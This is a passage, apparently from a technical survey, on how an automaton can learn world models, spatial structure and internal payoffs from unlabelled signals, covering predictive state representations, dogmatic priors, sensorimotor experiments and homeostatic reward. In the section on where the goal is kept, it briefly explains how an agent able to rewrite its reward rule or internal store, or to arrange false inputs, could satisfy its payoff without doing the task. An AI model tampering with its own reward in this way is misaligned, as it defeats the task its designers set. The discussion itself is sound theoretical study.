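The same program played every game, but it learned each one from scratch, and its designers adjusted its settings for each. For each game, they chose a tree depth between 32 and 96 bits, a planning distance between 2 and 12 steps, and a schedule of random actions. They added random actions to AIXI's formula because a program that plans only a few steps ahead often cannot detect the benefit of exploring. These experiments date from 2009 and 2010, and most later work on general agents uses neural networks trained in many simulators.

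Trees of limited depth also cannot represent some very simple worlds. On the ring with one lamp, an automaton can wait in a dark cell until its last 96 bits record nothing but waiting in the dark. Those bits no longer determine how many steps it is from the light. A longer window fails in the same way if the automaton waits longer, although a counter with four values is enough to keep track of its position indefinitely.

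### States made of predictions

An automaton can keep such a counter without a list of hidden states. Littman and Sutton (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, proposed storing predictions of future inputs instead. A test is a sequence of outputs paired with a sequence of inputs, and its prediction is the probability that those inputs will follow if the automaton emits those outputs. The automaton stores predictions for a few core tests, chosen so that the prediction for every other test is a weighted sum of the stored predictions. The number of core tests equals the rank of the matrix of histories and tests that Singh and colleagues defined.

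If we again leave out the flipped bits, two core tests are enough for the switch: "emit 0, receive lit" and "emit 1, receive lit". Their predictions are (1, 0) when the switch is on and (0, 1) when it is off. Neither test's prediction is a constant multiple of the other's, so no single prediction can be weighted to give both.

For the ring with one lamp, take these four tests:

| Hidden cell | Stay: lit | Step: lit | Step twice: dark, lit | Step three times: dark, dark, lit |
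|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each column contains a 1 in a row where all the others contain 0, so no column is a weighted sum of the others, and four predictions are necessary. They are also sufficient, because the prediction for any other test is the sum of the columns that match the cells where it succeeds. For example, "step twice: dark, dark" succeeds from cells 0 and 1, so its prediction is the first column plus the last.

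The automaton updates these numbers without referring to cells. If it emits y and receives x, the new prediction for a test is the old prediction for "y, x and then the test" divided by the old prediction for "y, x". Suppose it starts in an unknown dark cell, so its predictions are (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3). It steps and receives dark, which had probability 2/3. The new prediction for "step: lit" is the old prediction for "step twice: dark, lit", which was 1/3, divided by 2/3. This gives 1/2, and the whole list becomes (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0). A belief over the three dark cells gives the same probability of light.

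Littman and Sutton prove that this method never needs more predictions than the smallest partially observable Markov decision process for the same system needs hidden states. Singh and colleagues add that it can need far fewer, since three predictions exactly describe one system that no finite number of hidden states can. The method may need fewer still if it can combine predictions in ways other than a weighted sum. The switch then needs only one prediction, because the second is always 1 minus the first.

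Singh and colleagues expect this representation to be easier to learn from data than a model with hidden states, because everything in it refers to inputs and outputs. An automaton that stores predictions also never has to choose arbitrarily between describing its world as the switch and as the ring with two lamps, because both have the same two core predictions.

### Can a capable agent do without a world model?

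*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals, its behaviour alone determines an approximation to the world's transition probabilities. This limits how far an agent can avoid representing the world, although the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent needs no explicit representation because the world is its own best model.

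They assume a world with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, where every state can be reached from every other. The agent observes the full state and receives a goal, which may be a sequence such as "reach cell 2, then step and land in cell 3", or a choice between several such sequences. Its policy is deterministic, and its chance of achieving any goal of up to n stages is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

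The proof uses goals that amount to bets. Suppose that a step on the ring sometimes fails, that the input is the cell's number, and that P is the unknown probability that a step from cell 2 succeeds. An experimenter gives the agent this goal: either emit 0 now, and then at most 7 of the next 10 steps from cell 2 must succeed, or emit 1 now, and then more than 7 must succeed. If P is 0.8, "more than 7" has probability 0.68, so a perfect agent emits 1. Replace 7 with 8, and "at most 8" has probability 0.62, so the agent emits 0. The number at which the agent changes its answer places P near 0.8, and longer bets give a finer estimate. The error in the estimate P̂ satisfies

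|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.8 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.06 for a perfect agent and 0.08 for one that succeeds only half as often as possible (δ = 0.5). Even the weaker agent therefore encodes a good model, provided its goals are long enough. In experiments with a random world of 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with a low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The result doesn't extend to agents whose goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy may contain no information about the probabilities.

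Their theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but they note that it doesn't show that the agent uses that information to plan. Whoever extracts the model also has to know the world's states already in order to write the goals.

Full observation is the most restrictive assumption for an automaton that receives only O(w). The theorem covers the ring if the input is the cell's number, but not if it is a single bit. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and also allows random policies, as long as δ is below 1/2, since an agent with δ = 1/2 could answer every bet by tossing a coin. The goals still refer to hidden states, however, so an agent can achieve one without receiving any sign that it has.

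As Cifuentes points out, it follows that a near-optimal agent's answers reveal the transition probabilities even if every state produces the same input. No history in such a world could have taught the agent those probabilities. The theorem assumes that the agent is competent and derives what it must contain. It does not explain how an automaton could acquire that competence from its inputs.

Cifuentes also observes that an optimal agent does not need to know the underlying world if its goals refer to observations instead of states. An automaton whose payoff depends on its inputs and internal state has such goals. It can pursue any goal about light and dark on the ring with two lamps using the same policy as on the switch, so nobody could tell the two worlds apart from that policy. Cifuentes leaves open what an experimenter could recover in such cases.

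### What the prior has to supply

An automaton might try to avoid all expectations by treating every sequence of inputs as equally likely. Of the eight sequences of three bits, two begin with dark and then lit. One ends in dark and the other in lit, so after seeing dark and lit, the automaton gives each possible next input a probability of 1/2. The same happens after any history, even a thousand perfect alternations of dark and lit. Averaged over all sequences, every method of guessing is right half the time. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems.

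Leike and Hutter prove something similar for action. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. AIXI's Pareto optimality once counted in its favour, but over all computable worlds every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy and any rival that acts differently at some point, there is a world that replays a history leading up to that point, then gives reward 1 forever after the policy's action and 0 forever after the rival's. The rival does worse in that world, so it doesn't do at least as well as the policy in every world.

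Such a world contains a trap, and traps limit what even a good learner can achieve. Suppose that in one world button 0 leads to permanent reward and button 1 to permanent nothing, while in another the buttons are reversed. Whichever button the automaton presses first, in one of the two worlds it will never get any reward, and it learns this too late to change the outcome. Positive results therefore tend to exclude traps. Veness and colleagues prove that a Bayesian agent's average reward can approach the optimum, but their proof covers only worlds with fixed laws that meet two conditions. The agent must always be able to recover from a mistake, and a fixed number of recent steps must be enough to determine the probabilities of the next input. Without flipped bits, the switch meets both conditions. The ring with one lamp has no traps either, but it fails the second condition because, however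 many recent steps are counted, a long enough wait in the dark leaves the last useful input outside them.

A bad prior can make an automaton behave as though there were a trap when there is none. Suppose the switch starts off, the reward is the input bit, and bits flip with probability 0.1 as before. Add a second candidate that is identical to the first until the automaton emits a 1, after which every reward is 0. Give this trap a prior weight of 0.95. Emitting 0 earns an average of 0.1 per step in either world. Turning the switch on and leaving it on would earn 0.9 per step if the switch is real and nothing if it is a trap, an average of 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. So the automaton keeps emitting 0. As long as it does, both candidates predict the same inputs, so their weights never change and the automaton never learns that there is no trap.

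Leike and Hutter apply this construction to AIXI with a "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy, even a poor one, they build a prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a small chosen threshold. The prior still gives some weight to every computable world. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it can make AIXI follow a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior", under which an AIXI with a finite lifetime regards all actions as equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl, a version with limits on program length and computing time, from taking any action.

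Prediction alone depends much less on the choice of universal machine U than action does. Changing U changes the length of the shortest program for any sequence by at most a constant, so a predictor with a poorly chosen U makes only a limited number of extra errors. An agent with a poorly chosen U may never take the actions that would correct its mistaken beliefs. Exploring beyond what the prior recommends helps the agent discover that a trap it expects isn't there, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as one way to add such exploration. But exploration can also lead the agent into real traps. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp, an exploring agent with an optimality guarantee, has to take actions that it rates as very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

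Leike and Hutter agree that their dogmatic priors are unnatural choices, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural prior. One possible test is to require that the new machine and some reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program. For a threshold of 1/1000, the dogmatic machine needs only 10 extra bits to simulate the reference machine. The length of the program for the reverse simulation depends mainly on the length of the policy, so it stays short for a simple bad policy such as "do nothing". The test also requires someone to choose the reference machine.

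A designer can therefore leave T and O out of the program but must still build in expectations about them. In a Bayesian automaton, these expectations are the candidates and their weights. STeLLA had no explicit prior, but its designers built a comparable expectation into F by assuming that similar patterns of lights require the same button.

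## Can it discover space and its own body from unlabelled signals?

The ring sends its automaton one bit, but a robot may have hundreds of input channels. Suppose its automaton receives them as a numbered list that doesn't show which inputs come from a camera, a touch sensor or a battery gauge. The output channels are also identified only by number. The automaton is not given the information that output 2 turns a wheel, or that there is a space for the wheel to roll through.

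One could still try to forecast these inputs with a general prediction method, but a forecast doesn't show which sensors are side by side or how many ways the robot can move. Several research groups have tried to infer such facts from the signals alone.

### A robot with 29 unnamed inputs

Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, simulated a robot in a 6-by-4-metre room. Ten times a second, its learning agent received 29 numbers and sent back two. The first 24 inputs were distances to the nearest object in 24 directions, up to one metre, except that the 21st sensor was broken and always gave 0.2. Input 25 was the battery voltage, and the last four came from a compass. The two outputs set the speeds of the right and left treads, as on a tank. The agent was given only the number of inputs and outputs, and the fact that nothing changes when both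 outputs are zero.

It began by driving at random for five minutes and measuring how similarly each pair of sensors behaved. One measure was the average difference between their values at the same moment:

diff(i, j) = average over time of |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)|.

The other measure compared how often each sensor took each value over the whole run, which separates an on-off touch sensor from a light sensor that can take any value. Two sensors counted as similar if they were close on both measures, and the agent then joined chains of similar sensors into groups. It needed the chains because distance sensors on opposite sides of the robot often give different readings, although each one is similar to its neighbours. The 23 working distance sensors formed one group. The broken sensor, the battery gauge and the four compass bits each stayed ungrouped.

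Next, the agent placed the 23 sensors as points on a map, so that the distance between any two points was as close as possible to diff(i, j). An exact fit could require 22 dimensions, but two accounted for most of the variation, so the agent kept two. The points formed a ring with a gap at the broken sensor. The same procedure produced a grid for another simulated robot, a camera of 5 × 5 light sensors sliding over a picture.

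The map depends on the room as well as the body, because diff compares sensor readings. In a room six metres long and half a metre wide, sensors on opposite sides of the robot gave similar readings, and the best fit needed four dimensions. When Pierce and Kuipers forced the points into three dimensions, the pattern looked like the stitching on a baseball.

With a map of its sensors, the agent could describe motion as a flow of values across the map. It tried many combinations of tread speeds for 20 minutes and averaged the flow that each one produced. It then used principal component analysis, which finds a few patterns whose weighted sums approximate all the data, to identify the main effects of the motors. The strongest was the flow caused by turning on the spot, and the next was the flow caused by driving straight. The tread speeds that best produced them were (−0.66, 0.74), with the treads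 running in opposite directions, and (0.74, 0.68), with both running forwards. The agent could then use "turn" and "advance" as its commands instead of tread speeds.

To build control laws, the agent computed new quantities from its inputs, such as the largest reading or a local minimum on the ring, and tested whether "turn" and "advance" changed them predictably. Only the local minimum, which an observer would recognise as the distance to a nearby wall, passed this test. Turning didn't change it. Advancing reduced it if the minimum was towards the front of the ring, increased it if it was towards the back and left it constant if it was at the side. The agent could therefore bring this number to a target value, then advance while using small turns to hold it there, which amounted to following a wall even though its program contained no concept of one.

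In a circular room three metres across, the agent could advance only a few steps before its distance to the curved wall changed. It classified the effect of advancing as unpredictable, so no quantity passed the test and the agent learned no control laws.

In the rectangular room, each behaviour ended when another became available, for instance when following one wall brought a second within range. The agent named the input list at each stopping point and treated nearly identical lists as the same "view". Pierce and Kuipers chose the behaviours for a tour on which the agent recorded 12 views and recognized a corner when it returned there. Records of the form "view, behaviour, next view" are enough to draw a graph of places if each view occurs in only one place. Pierce and Kuipers described how to build the graph but left building it for later.

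The agent's models of its sensors and motors also worked in a T-shaped room, where it relearned its control laws after the experimenters erased them. This suggests it had learned something about its body and not only about the first room. But Pierce and Kuipers had supplied the statistics, the templates for the control laws and the list of ways to compute new quantities. They note that the camera robot would have needed additions to that list. The simulation also had no sensor noise, inertia or other moving objects. Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues later described this work in *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH* as solving "a very restricted version" of the problem.

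### Counting the changes that cancel

The agent's map had two dimensions because its sensors formed a ring. The same ring could be mounted on a flying robot, which moves in three dimensions, so working out how many dimensions the surrounding space has requires something that doesn't depend on how the sensors are arranged.

The mathematician Henri Poincaré suggested looking for space in the changes that an observer can cancel by moving, which he called "compensable". If a red ball moves one metre away, its image changes, but the observer can restore the image by walking one metre after it. The ball turning blue is not compensable, because no movement by the observer will make it look red again.

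Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is there something out there?*, turned this idea into a way to count dimensions. Let p be the number of independent ways in which the input can change when only the body moves, q the number when only the world changes, and b the number when both do. The Neurorobotics Project's *Documentation* for a re-implementation of their method gives the number of independent compensable changes, in slightly different notation, as

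d = p + q − b.

The formula works because any input change that the body and the world can each produce is counted in both p and q, but only once in b.

Suppose an eye can slide along a line and adjust its pupil. It faces a lamp that slides along a parallel line, and its input is the position and brightness of the lamp's image, where brightness doesn't depend on distance. The eye can change both numbers, so p = 2. The lamp can change only the position, so q = 1. Together they change only two numbers, so b = 2 and d = 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, the dimension of the line.

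In *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues applied the idea to a simulated rat's head surrounded by nine lights. The head had eight whiskers, two ears, and two eyes with 80 light-sensitive cells in total. A random matrix mixed the 90 signals from these sensors into 300 inputs. Another random matrix turned the algorithm's 300 outputs into 16 control parameters, six for the position and orientation of the head and five for each eye.

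With the lights still, the algorithm found 14 independent input changes rather than 16, because the pupil and eyelids of each eye have the same effect of regulating the amount of light. With the outputs fixed and the lights moving, it found 27, three for each light. With both changing, it found 35, which gives 14 + 27 − 35 = 6. A rigid object in three-dimensional space can move in exactly six independent ways, by sliding along three axes and turning about three. The algorithm also computed outputs that produced six such rigid movements of the whole head, whereas random outputs had moved the head and eyes without coordination.

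Finding six independent movements does not by itself establish that space has three dimensions. A body that slides and turns on a flat floor has three independent movements, and so does a body that slides in three directions but can't turn. To tell them apart, one has to check whether the order of movements matters. A step followed by a quarter turn leaves the body in a different place from a quarter turn followed by a step, but two slides end in the same place in either order. Philipona and colleagues had not yet included this check in the simulation, so their six movements were arbitrary mixtures of slides and turns.

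A compensable change also doesn't have to be a movement. The Neurorobotics Project points out that half-closing the eyes can cancel a doubling of the light. If the lamp in the simple example can also change its brightness, q and d both rise to 2, although the lamp still moves on a line. The rat's nine lights moved but kept the same brightness. If their brightness had varied, the rat could have cancelled a uniform brightening of all nine by narrowing both pupils, which would have added a seventh "dimension".

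A count also doesn't describe the shape of the set of positions. *Learning agent's spatial configuration* (2018) describes a simulated arm with a retina at its tip and more joints than it needs, so different joint angles can put the retina in the same place. The agent recovered a set shaped like a plane combined with a circle, where the plane corresponds to the retina's position and the circle to its orientation.

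### Matching inputs before and after a shift

*Space as an Invention of Active Agents* (Terekhov and O'Regan, 2016) starts with an agent whose single light sensor slides along a line inside its body. The agent receives the sensor's reading and a signal from the muscle that moves the sensor, which is a distorted measure of the sensor's position. In the made-up example below, the muscle signal is the square of the position, and each scene shifts one place to the right.

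| Muscle signal | Scene A before | Scene A after | Scene B before | Scene B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 |

In scene A, the agent gets reading 5 at muscle signal 0 before the shift and at signal 1 afterwards. Reading 2 moves from signal 1 to 4, and reading 7 moves from signal 4 to 9. The agent stores these pairs of signals as a function: 0 → 1, 1 → 4, 4 → 9. Scene B has different readings but gives the same function. The function therefore describes the shift regardless of what shifted, even though the agent has no undistorted measure of distance.

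Terekhov and O'Regan also simulated a two-dimensional agent with nine light sensors on a sliding retina, which learned 8,281 such functions. It could then recognize the same displacement whether a circle, square, triangle or star had moved, and tell when different routes of two to four segments ended in the same place. The agent didn't need rigid shifts to be labelled in advance, because in pilot runs, stretching the scene produced less than 3% as many matching pairs as shifting it. Because its retina could slide but not rotate, the agent would treat an object's position as spatial and its orientation as something more like colour.

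Terekhov and O'Regan's agents act only by moving a sensor inside the body. If a robot can also drive itself across a room, it can receive different inputs at the same joint angles, even when nothing else in the room has changed. Godon, Argentieri and Gas (2020), in *A Formal Account of Structuring Motor Actions With Sensory Prediction for a Naive Agent*, therefore study how actions combine instead of where the robot is. They prove that, under their assumptions, an agent can infer how its actions combine from its predictions of how each action changes its inputs.

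For example, suppose cells 0 to 3 of the ring send the arbitrary codes 7, 2, 9 and 4. The automaton learns that a step changes 7 to 2, 2 to 9, 9 to 4 and 4 to 7. Applying this prediction four times returns every code to itself, so four steps are equivalent to staying put, and three more steps undo one. The automaton can work this out without knowing that the codes stand for places.

### What has to stay the same

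Each method depends on some regularity in the world or the body. Pierce and Kuipers's method needs neighbouring sensors to give similar readings. The human retina doesn't meet this condition well, because the same feature excites different patterns of cells at its centre and its edge. *Grounding the Experience of a Visual Field through Sensorimotor Contingencies* (Laflaquière, 2018) proposes linking such patterns through movement. In its simulated camera, a feature produces 100 numbers in the central patch but only 25 in any of the eight outer patches. For each eye movement, the agent records which pattern in one patch tends to follow which pattern in another. It treats strongly linked patterns as the same feature, however different their numbers are.

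The methods also need movements with repeatable effects. Terekhov and O'Regan rely on a one-to-one relation between muscle signal and sensor position, and say that their algorithm would need changes for an agent with legs, which can repeat a leg movement and end up somewhere new. Godon and colleagues require that every action can be undone, if necessary by a series of other actions, as on the ring. They also consider only where an action starts and ends, and ignore effort and momentum.

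Some methods require a motionless world, and others require a changing one. Pierce and Kuipers assumed that nothing moves unless the robot does. The rat's algorithm needed the world to be motionless in one stage and to change in another. An automaton can hold its own outputs constant, but it can't stop the world from changing. In the simulation, the experimenters arranged the stages.

Laflaquière, Hemion and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Perception*, argue that an agent in a permanently still world has no reason to assume anything exists outside it, because its own movements account for every input. They simulated a rotating sensor that measured its distance to a wall, which occasionally moved between 15 positions. The agent recorded how often each combination of motor position and reading followed another, and grouped the combinations that often led to one another. Each group corresponded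 to one position of the wall, although the agent was never told when the wall moved. The method works only if the wall rarely moves, since otherwise the groups would merge.

### Whose space is it?

One interpretation is that these agents discover a space that was already there. The simulated rat supports this, because the algorithm found the right number of rigid movements even though the signals passed through two random mixing matrices. Philipona and colleagues also prove that re-encoding the inputs without losing information doesn't change which combinations of outputs and world states produce the same input, so the result doesn't depend on how the inputs are encoded. However, the programmers had written three-dimensional geometry into the simulator, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can recover such a geometry where one exists, but not that one exists whenever the algorithm reports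 six dimensions.

Terekhov and O'Regan defend the other interpretation, that space is a compact summary of how inputs depend on outputs. They describe an agent that never moves and only hears continuous notes, through a single hair cell whose stiffness it can adjust to respond to different pitches. When a chord moves up or down in pitch, the agent can match its readings before and after, as the sliding light sensor did. It builds a "space" in which positions are pitches and distances are musical intervals. They suggest that the space humans perceive could likewise be a simplification, and that the world might have further dimensions that people perceive as non-spatial because no human movement can compensate for changes in them.

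In *Beyond the internalist externalist debate*, Lenay and Steiner (2010) object to taking physical space for granted before explaining perception, arguing that this creates the problem of how a subject in one place can perceive an object in another. The toy-world simulations show how much an automaton could learn about space from its signals, but they don't settle that dispute.

If somebody occasionally moves both lamps one cell forward in the ring with lamps in cells 0 and 2, the automaton's input switches between light and dark, and the automaton can undo the change by taking one step. Moving the lamps two cells doesn't change the input. The automaton therefore finds two positions and a movement that swaps them. It would find the same two positions if its world were the equivalent switch, which has no places, and somebody else occasionally toggled it.

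The number two is still not arbitrary. On the ring with one lamp, an automaton that compares whole circuits finds four positions. One that assumed only two would predict light after every second step and often receive dark. Experience can therefore refute the recovered space as a description of the world. That description covers only how inputs respond to outputs, so it leaves open whether the positions are places, pitches or the two settings of a switch.

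## Where is the goal kept?

An automaton that has found four positions on the ring has no reason yet to prefer one over another. It needs a numerical score for what happens. The world can supply the score by sending a reward as part of the input, as STeLLA's reward light did, or the automaton can compute the payoff u(x, s) itself.

Reinforcement learning usually keeps the goal outside the agent. By convention, anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to its environment. The reward defines the task, so an agent that could rewrite the rule for computing reward could swap the task for an easier one. The rule is therefore treated as part of the environment, even if it runs on a chip inside the robot. The agent may still know the rule perfectly well, because the boundary depends only on what the agent can control.

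The convention fits animals badly. An animal doesn't receive a number from the food it eats, and how much the food motivates it depends on how hungry it is. Psychologists therefore distinguish rewards, which are objects or events, from the reward signals that neurons produce. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues redraw the usual diagram to match. They divide the environment into an external part and an internal part. The internal part includes the animal's muscles and the source of all its reward signals, so the "agent" is only the part that makes decisions. In their view, this makes the theory less misleading without materially changing it.

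### Moving the boundary

A reward sent by the world and a payoff computed inside the machine can each be converted into the other. If the world sends an observation o and a reward r, then the input is x = (o, r), and the payoff u(x, s) = r copies the second part. To convert the other way, we can redraw the boundary so that the part of the machine that computes u belongs to the world and sends its result to the learning rule as a reward. If u reads something in the internal state s, such as a store of energy, that store has to move to the world's side too.

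However, a reward sent by the world can carry extra information. Suppose the automaton is in one of two interface-equivalent copies of the ring with two lamps, one started in cell 0 and the other in cell 2. If the world sends a point for each step in cell 0, the copies are no longer equivalent, because the first reward shows which copy the automaton is in. A reward computed from the lamp's bit could not distinguish the copies.

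The worry about control doesn't disappear when u moves inside. Experience changes only s, so the automaton can't rewrite its payoff function. But u reads s. If learning could overwrite the energy store directly, the automaton could set it to the ideal value and do nothing else. The store therefore needs an update rule of its own within F, one that responds to inputs and that learning cannot touch. (An automaton might still satisfy its payoff by arranging false inputs, which is a separate problem.)

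If the reward is external, someone writing simulators has to include scoring code in each one, in addition to T and O. An internal payoff removes that work because the scoring is part of the automaton.

Many existing worlds have no scoring code. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) train agents to operate phone apps from screenshots and written instructions. Since the apps don't grade the agent, a separate verification module produces the rewards from completed attempts. The researchers formally define the reward as any function from a history and an action to a number, without assuming whether it comes from the environment or the agent. They propose to move verification into the agent by gradually replacing outside judges, such as language models, with learned equivalents. Their experiments cover only the first stage of this plan, improving the policy.

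Singh, Lewis and Barto had already observed in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that reinforcement learning leaves the source and nature of rewards unspecified.

### Two payoffs in two worlds

Comparing the switch with the ring with one lamp shows what an internal payoff carries from world to world. The simplest payoff is u = 1 when the input is lit and 0 when it is dark. The ring's best rule for this payoff, "stay if lit, step if dark", is also best on the switch. In either world, the automaton receives 1 on every step once it reaches the light.

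Now give the automaton an energy store e, which is part of its internal state. At each step,

e(t) = e(t−1) − 1 + 3x(t), and u = −|e(t) − 5|.

A lit step raises the store by 2 and a dark step lowers it by 1. To keep the store near 5 indefinitely, the automaton must be lit one step in three. It can easily do this on the switch by repeating the pattern lit, dark, dark. This is impossible on the ring, because once the automaton leaves the light it must pass through three dark cells before it gets back.

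The shortest cycle on the ring that balances the store has six steps, two lit and four dark, so the automaton has to wait for one step in a dark cell. The average payoff of this cycle is −1 at best. The automaton does better with a nine-step cycle of two laps, in which it never waits in the dark and spends one step in the light on one lap and two on the next.

| Step | Switch | Store | Output | Ring cell | Store | Output |
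|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lit | 6 | 1 | 0 (lit) | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | dark | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | dark | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | lit | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | dark | 5 | 0 | 0 (lit) | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | dark | 4 | 1 | 0 (lit) | 7 | 1 |
| 7 | lit | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | dark | 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 9 | dark | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Over nine steps, the distances from 5 add up to 6 on the switch and 8 on the ring, so the average payoffs are −2/3 and −8/9. No agent can average more than −2/3 in the long run in any world with this interface. A rise of 2 and a fall of 1 differ by 3, so over any three successive steps, a store that started at a whole number takes one value from each of the sequences 2, 5, 8, ..., 1, 4, 7, ... and 3, 6, 9, .... The values closest to 5 in these sequences are 5, 4 and 6, and their distances from 5 add up to 2.

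The payoff function works unchanged in both worlds, but the automaton has to learn a new policy in each. The policy for the switch is to emit 1 when the light is on. When the light is off, it is to emit 0 if the store is at 5 or more and 1 otherwise. If the automaton follows that policy on the ring, it soon steps all the time. Each lap then adds 2 and subtracts 3, so the store runs down without limit. The policy for the ring is to step when the light is off. When the light is on, it is to stay if the store is at 5 or less and step otherwise. If the automaton follows that policy on the switch, starting with the light on and the store at 6, it toggles at every step, so the store gains 1 every two steps and overfills.

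### Keeping the body near a set point

A payoff that penalizes distance from a target is a simple model of homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps quantities such as temperature and blood glucose within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, treat the body's condition as a point with one coordinate hᵢ for each regulated quantity. Each quantity has a set point hᵢ*, and the "drive" D measures how far the body is from all of them:

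D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m), summed over the quantities i.

Keramati and Gutkin choose exponents n > m > 1 so that food is worth more to a hungrier animal. With n = 4 and m = 2, for example, the drive of the ring's automaton would be the square of the store's distance from 5. Raising the store from 1 to 3 would then reduce the drive by 12, and raising it from 3 to 5 would reduce it by 4. If the drive were the plain distance |e − 5|, each change would reduce it by 2.

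They define reward as the drop in drive from one moment to the next, D(t) − D(t+1), whereas the payoff on the ring was the negative of the drive itself. They prove that the two lead to the same behaviour, provided the agent discounts the future, which means multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ for some γ below 1. In discrete steps the proof takes one line. Collecting the terms for each moment, the discounted total of the rewards is

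D(0) − (1 − γ) [D(1) + γD(2) + γ²D(3) + …].

Because the starting drive D(0) is fixed, the policy that maximizes this total also minimizes the discounted sum of later drives.

Without discounting, the equivalence fails because the intermediate drives cancel, leaving a total reward over any stretch equal to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. The six-step and nine-step cycles would both score zero, and so would a cycle in which the store swings from 5 to 50 and back. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an animal rewarded in this way has to discount the future to stay healthy.

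Keramati and Gutkin's model also covers actions that an animal takes before it has a deficit to correct. In an earlier experiment, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, and each injection followed a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. In the simulation, an agent that could choose between warming itself at the cue and doing nothing learned to warm itself, because this reduced the later deviation from its normal temperature. When the simulated ethanol stopped, the agent's temperature also rose above normal.

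*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defends this internal definition of reward for organisms in general and suggests extending it to autonomous robots. The paper also attributes some apparent departures from rational choice to the shape of the drive.

The ring automaton's store is a number in the machine, and its law is part of F. A robot's battery, by contrast, obeys laws of its own and can run flat, so it belongs to the world, and its charge has to reach the automaton as an input. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) uses this arrangement. Its agents receive readings of their surroundings and their own internal condition, and in one version of a partner's condition too. Reward is still the drop in drive. The paper also models "vulnerability", in which an agent in poor condition becomes less able to look after itself. This cannot happen on the ring, where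 the automaton steps equally well whatever the store contains. Reproducing it would mean putting the store into T and giving the simulator code for a body, though still none for scoring.

### Values attached to interactions

In Georgeon and Sakellariou's *Designing Environment-Agnostic Agents*, the agent's basic unit is an interaction, such as "move forward" or "bump", which combines an action with its result. The designer gives each interaction a fixed number, called its proclivity value, rather than starting from a task or a bodily need. The agent picks an interaction to attempt, and an interface layer returns the one that took place, so an attempt to move forward may return a bump. In the loop's notation, u depends on both the last output and the new input, which is possible if the internal state records the last output.

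The agent stores sequences of interactions, and the value of a sequence is the sum of the values of its interactions. The agent can therefore learn to accept an interaction worth −1 if it leads to one worth 5. In the first experiment, the agent could try to move forward, turn left or right, or touch what was ahead or to either side, and it received a single bit in return. Its program did not specify what any of these interactions meant.

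Suppose that on both the ring and the switch, stepping into the light is worth 2, stepping into the dark is worth −1 and staying put is worth 0. On the switch, the automaton should toggle forever, since each pair of steps earns 2 − 1 = 1. On the ring, with the same values, it should stay put in the long run, since a full lap earns 2 − 3 = −1.

Georgeon and Sakellariou call such values "drives" and distinguish them from goals, arguing that a programmer who sets a goal has usually decided in advance how the agent should interpret its inputs. The distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because their agent also maximizes a sum of numbers, and they acknowledge that their approach can count as a form of reward maximization. They also acknowledge that interesting behaviour depends on matching the values to the environment. If turning has a higher value than moving, for example, the agent learns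 to spin on the spot. The designer therefore uses some knowledge of the world to choose the values, even though the decision procedure contains none of it.

### Payoffs for learning

Bodily needs don't explain everything that animals do. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. Singh and colleagues cite such findings against the psychologist Clark Hull's theory that all motivation derives, directly or through learning, from reducing primary drives such as hunger and pain. Children also explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to learn that exploring leads to food. Singh and colleagues infer that evolution made exploration rewarding in itself.

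A reward for exploration can be defined without referring to anything in the world. One option is to reward surprise, for example by giving −ln p for an input that the automaton had expected with probability p. However, a fair coin is surprising forever, so an automaton that could choose between the coin and the ring would watch the coin, although it has nothing to learn from it.

Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, instead uses a reward for learning progress, an idea he takes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. When the automaton updates its world model, it keeps the old version for comparison. After H more inputs it computes

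r = (old model's loss on those inputs) − (new model's loss on those inputs),

where the loss is the sum of −ln p over the H inputs. The reward is positive if the update improved the predictions. With a fair coin, no update can improve on a probability of 1/2, so there is nothing to earn.

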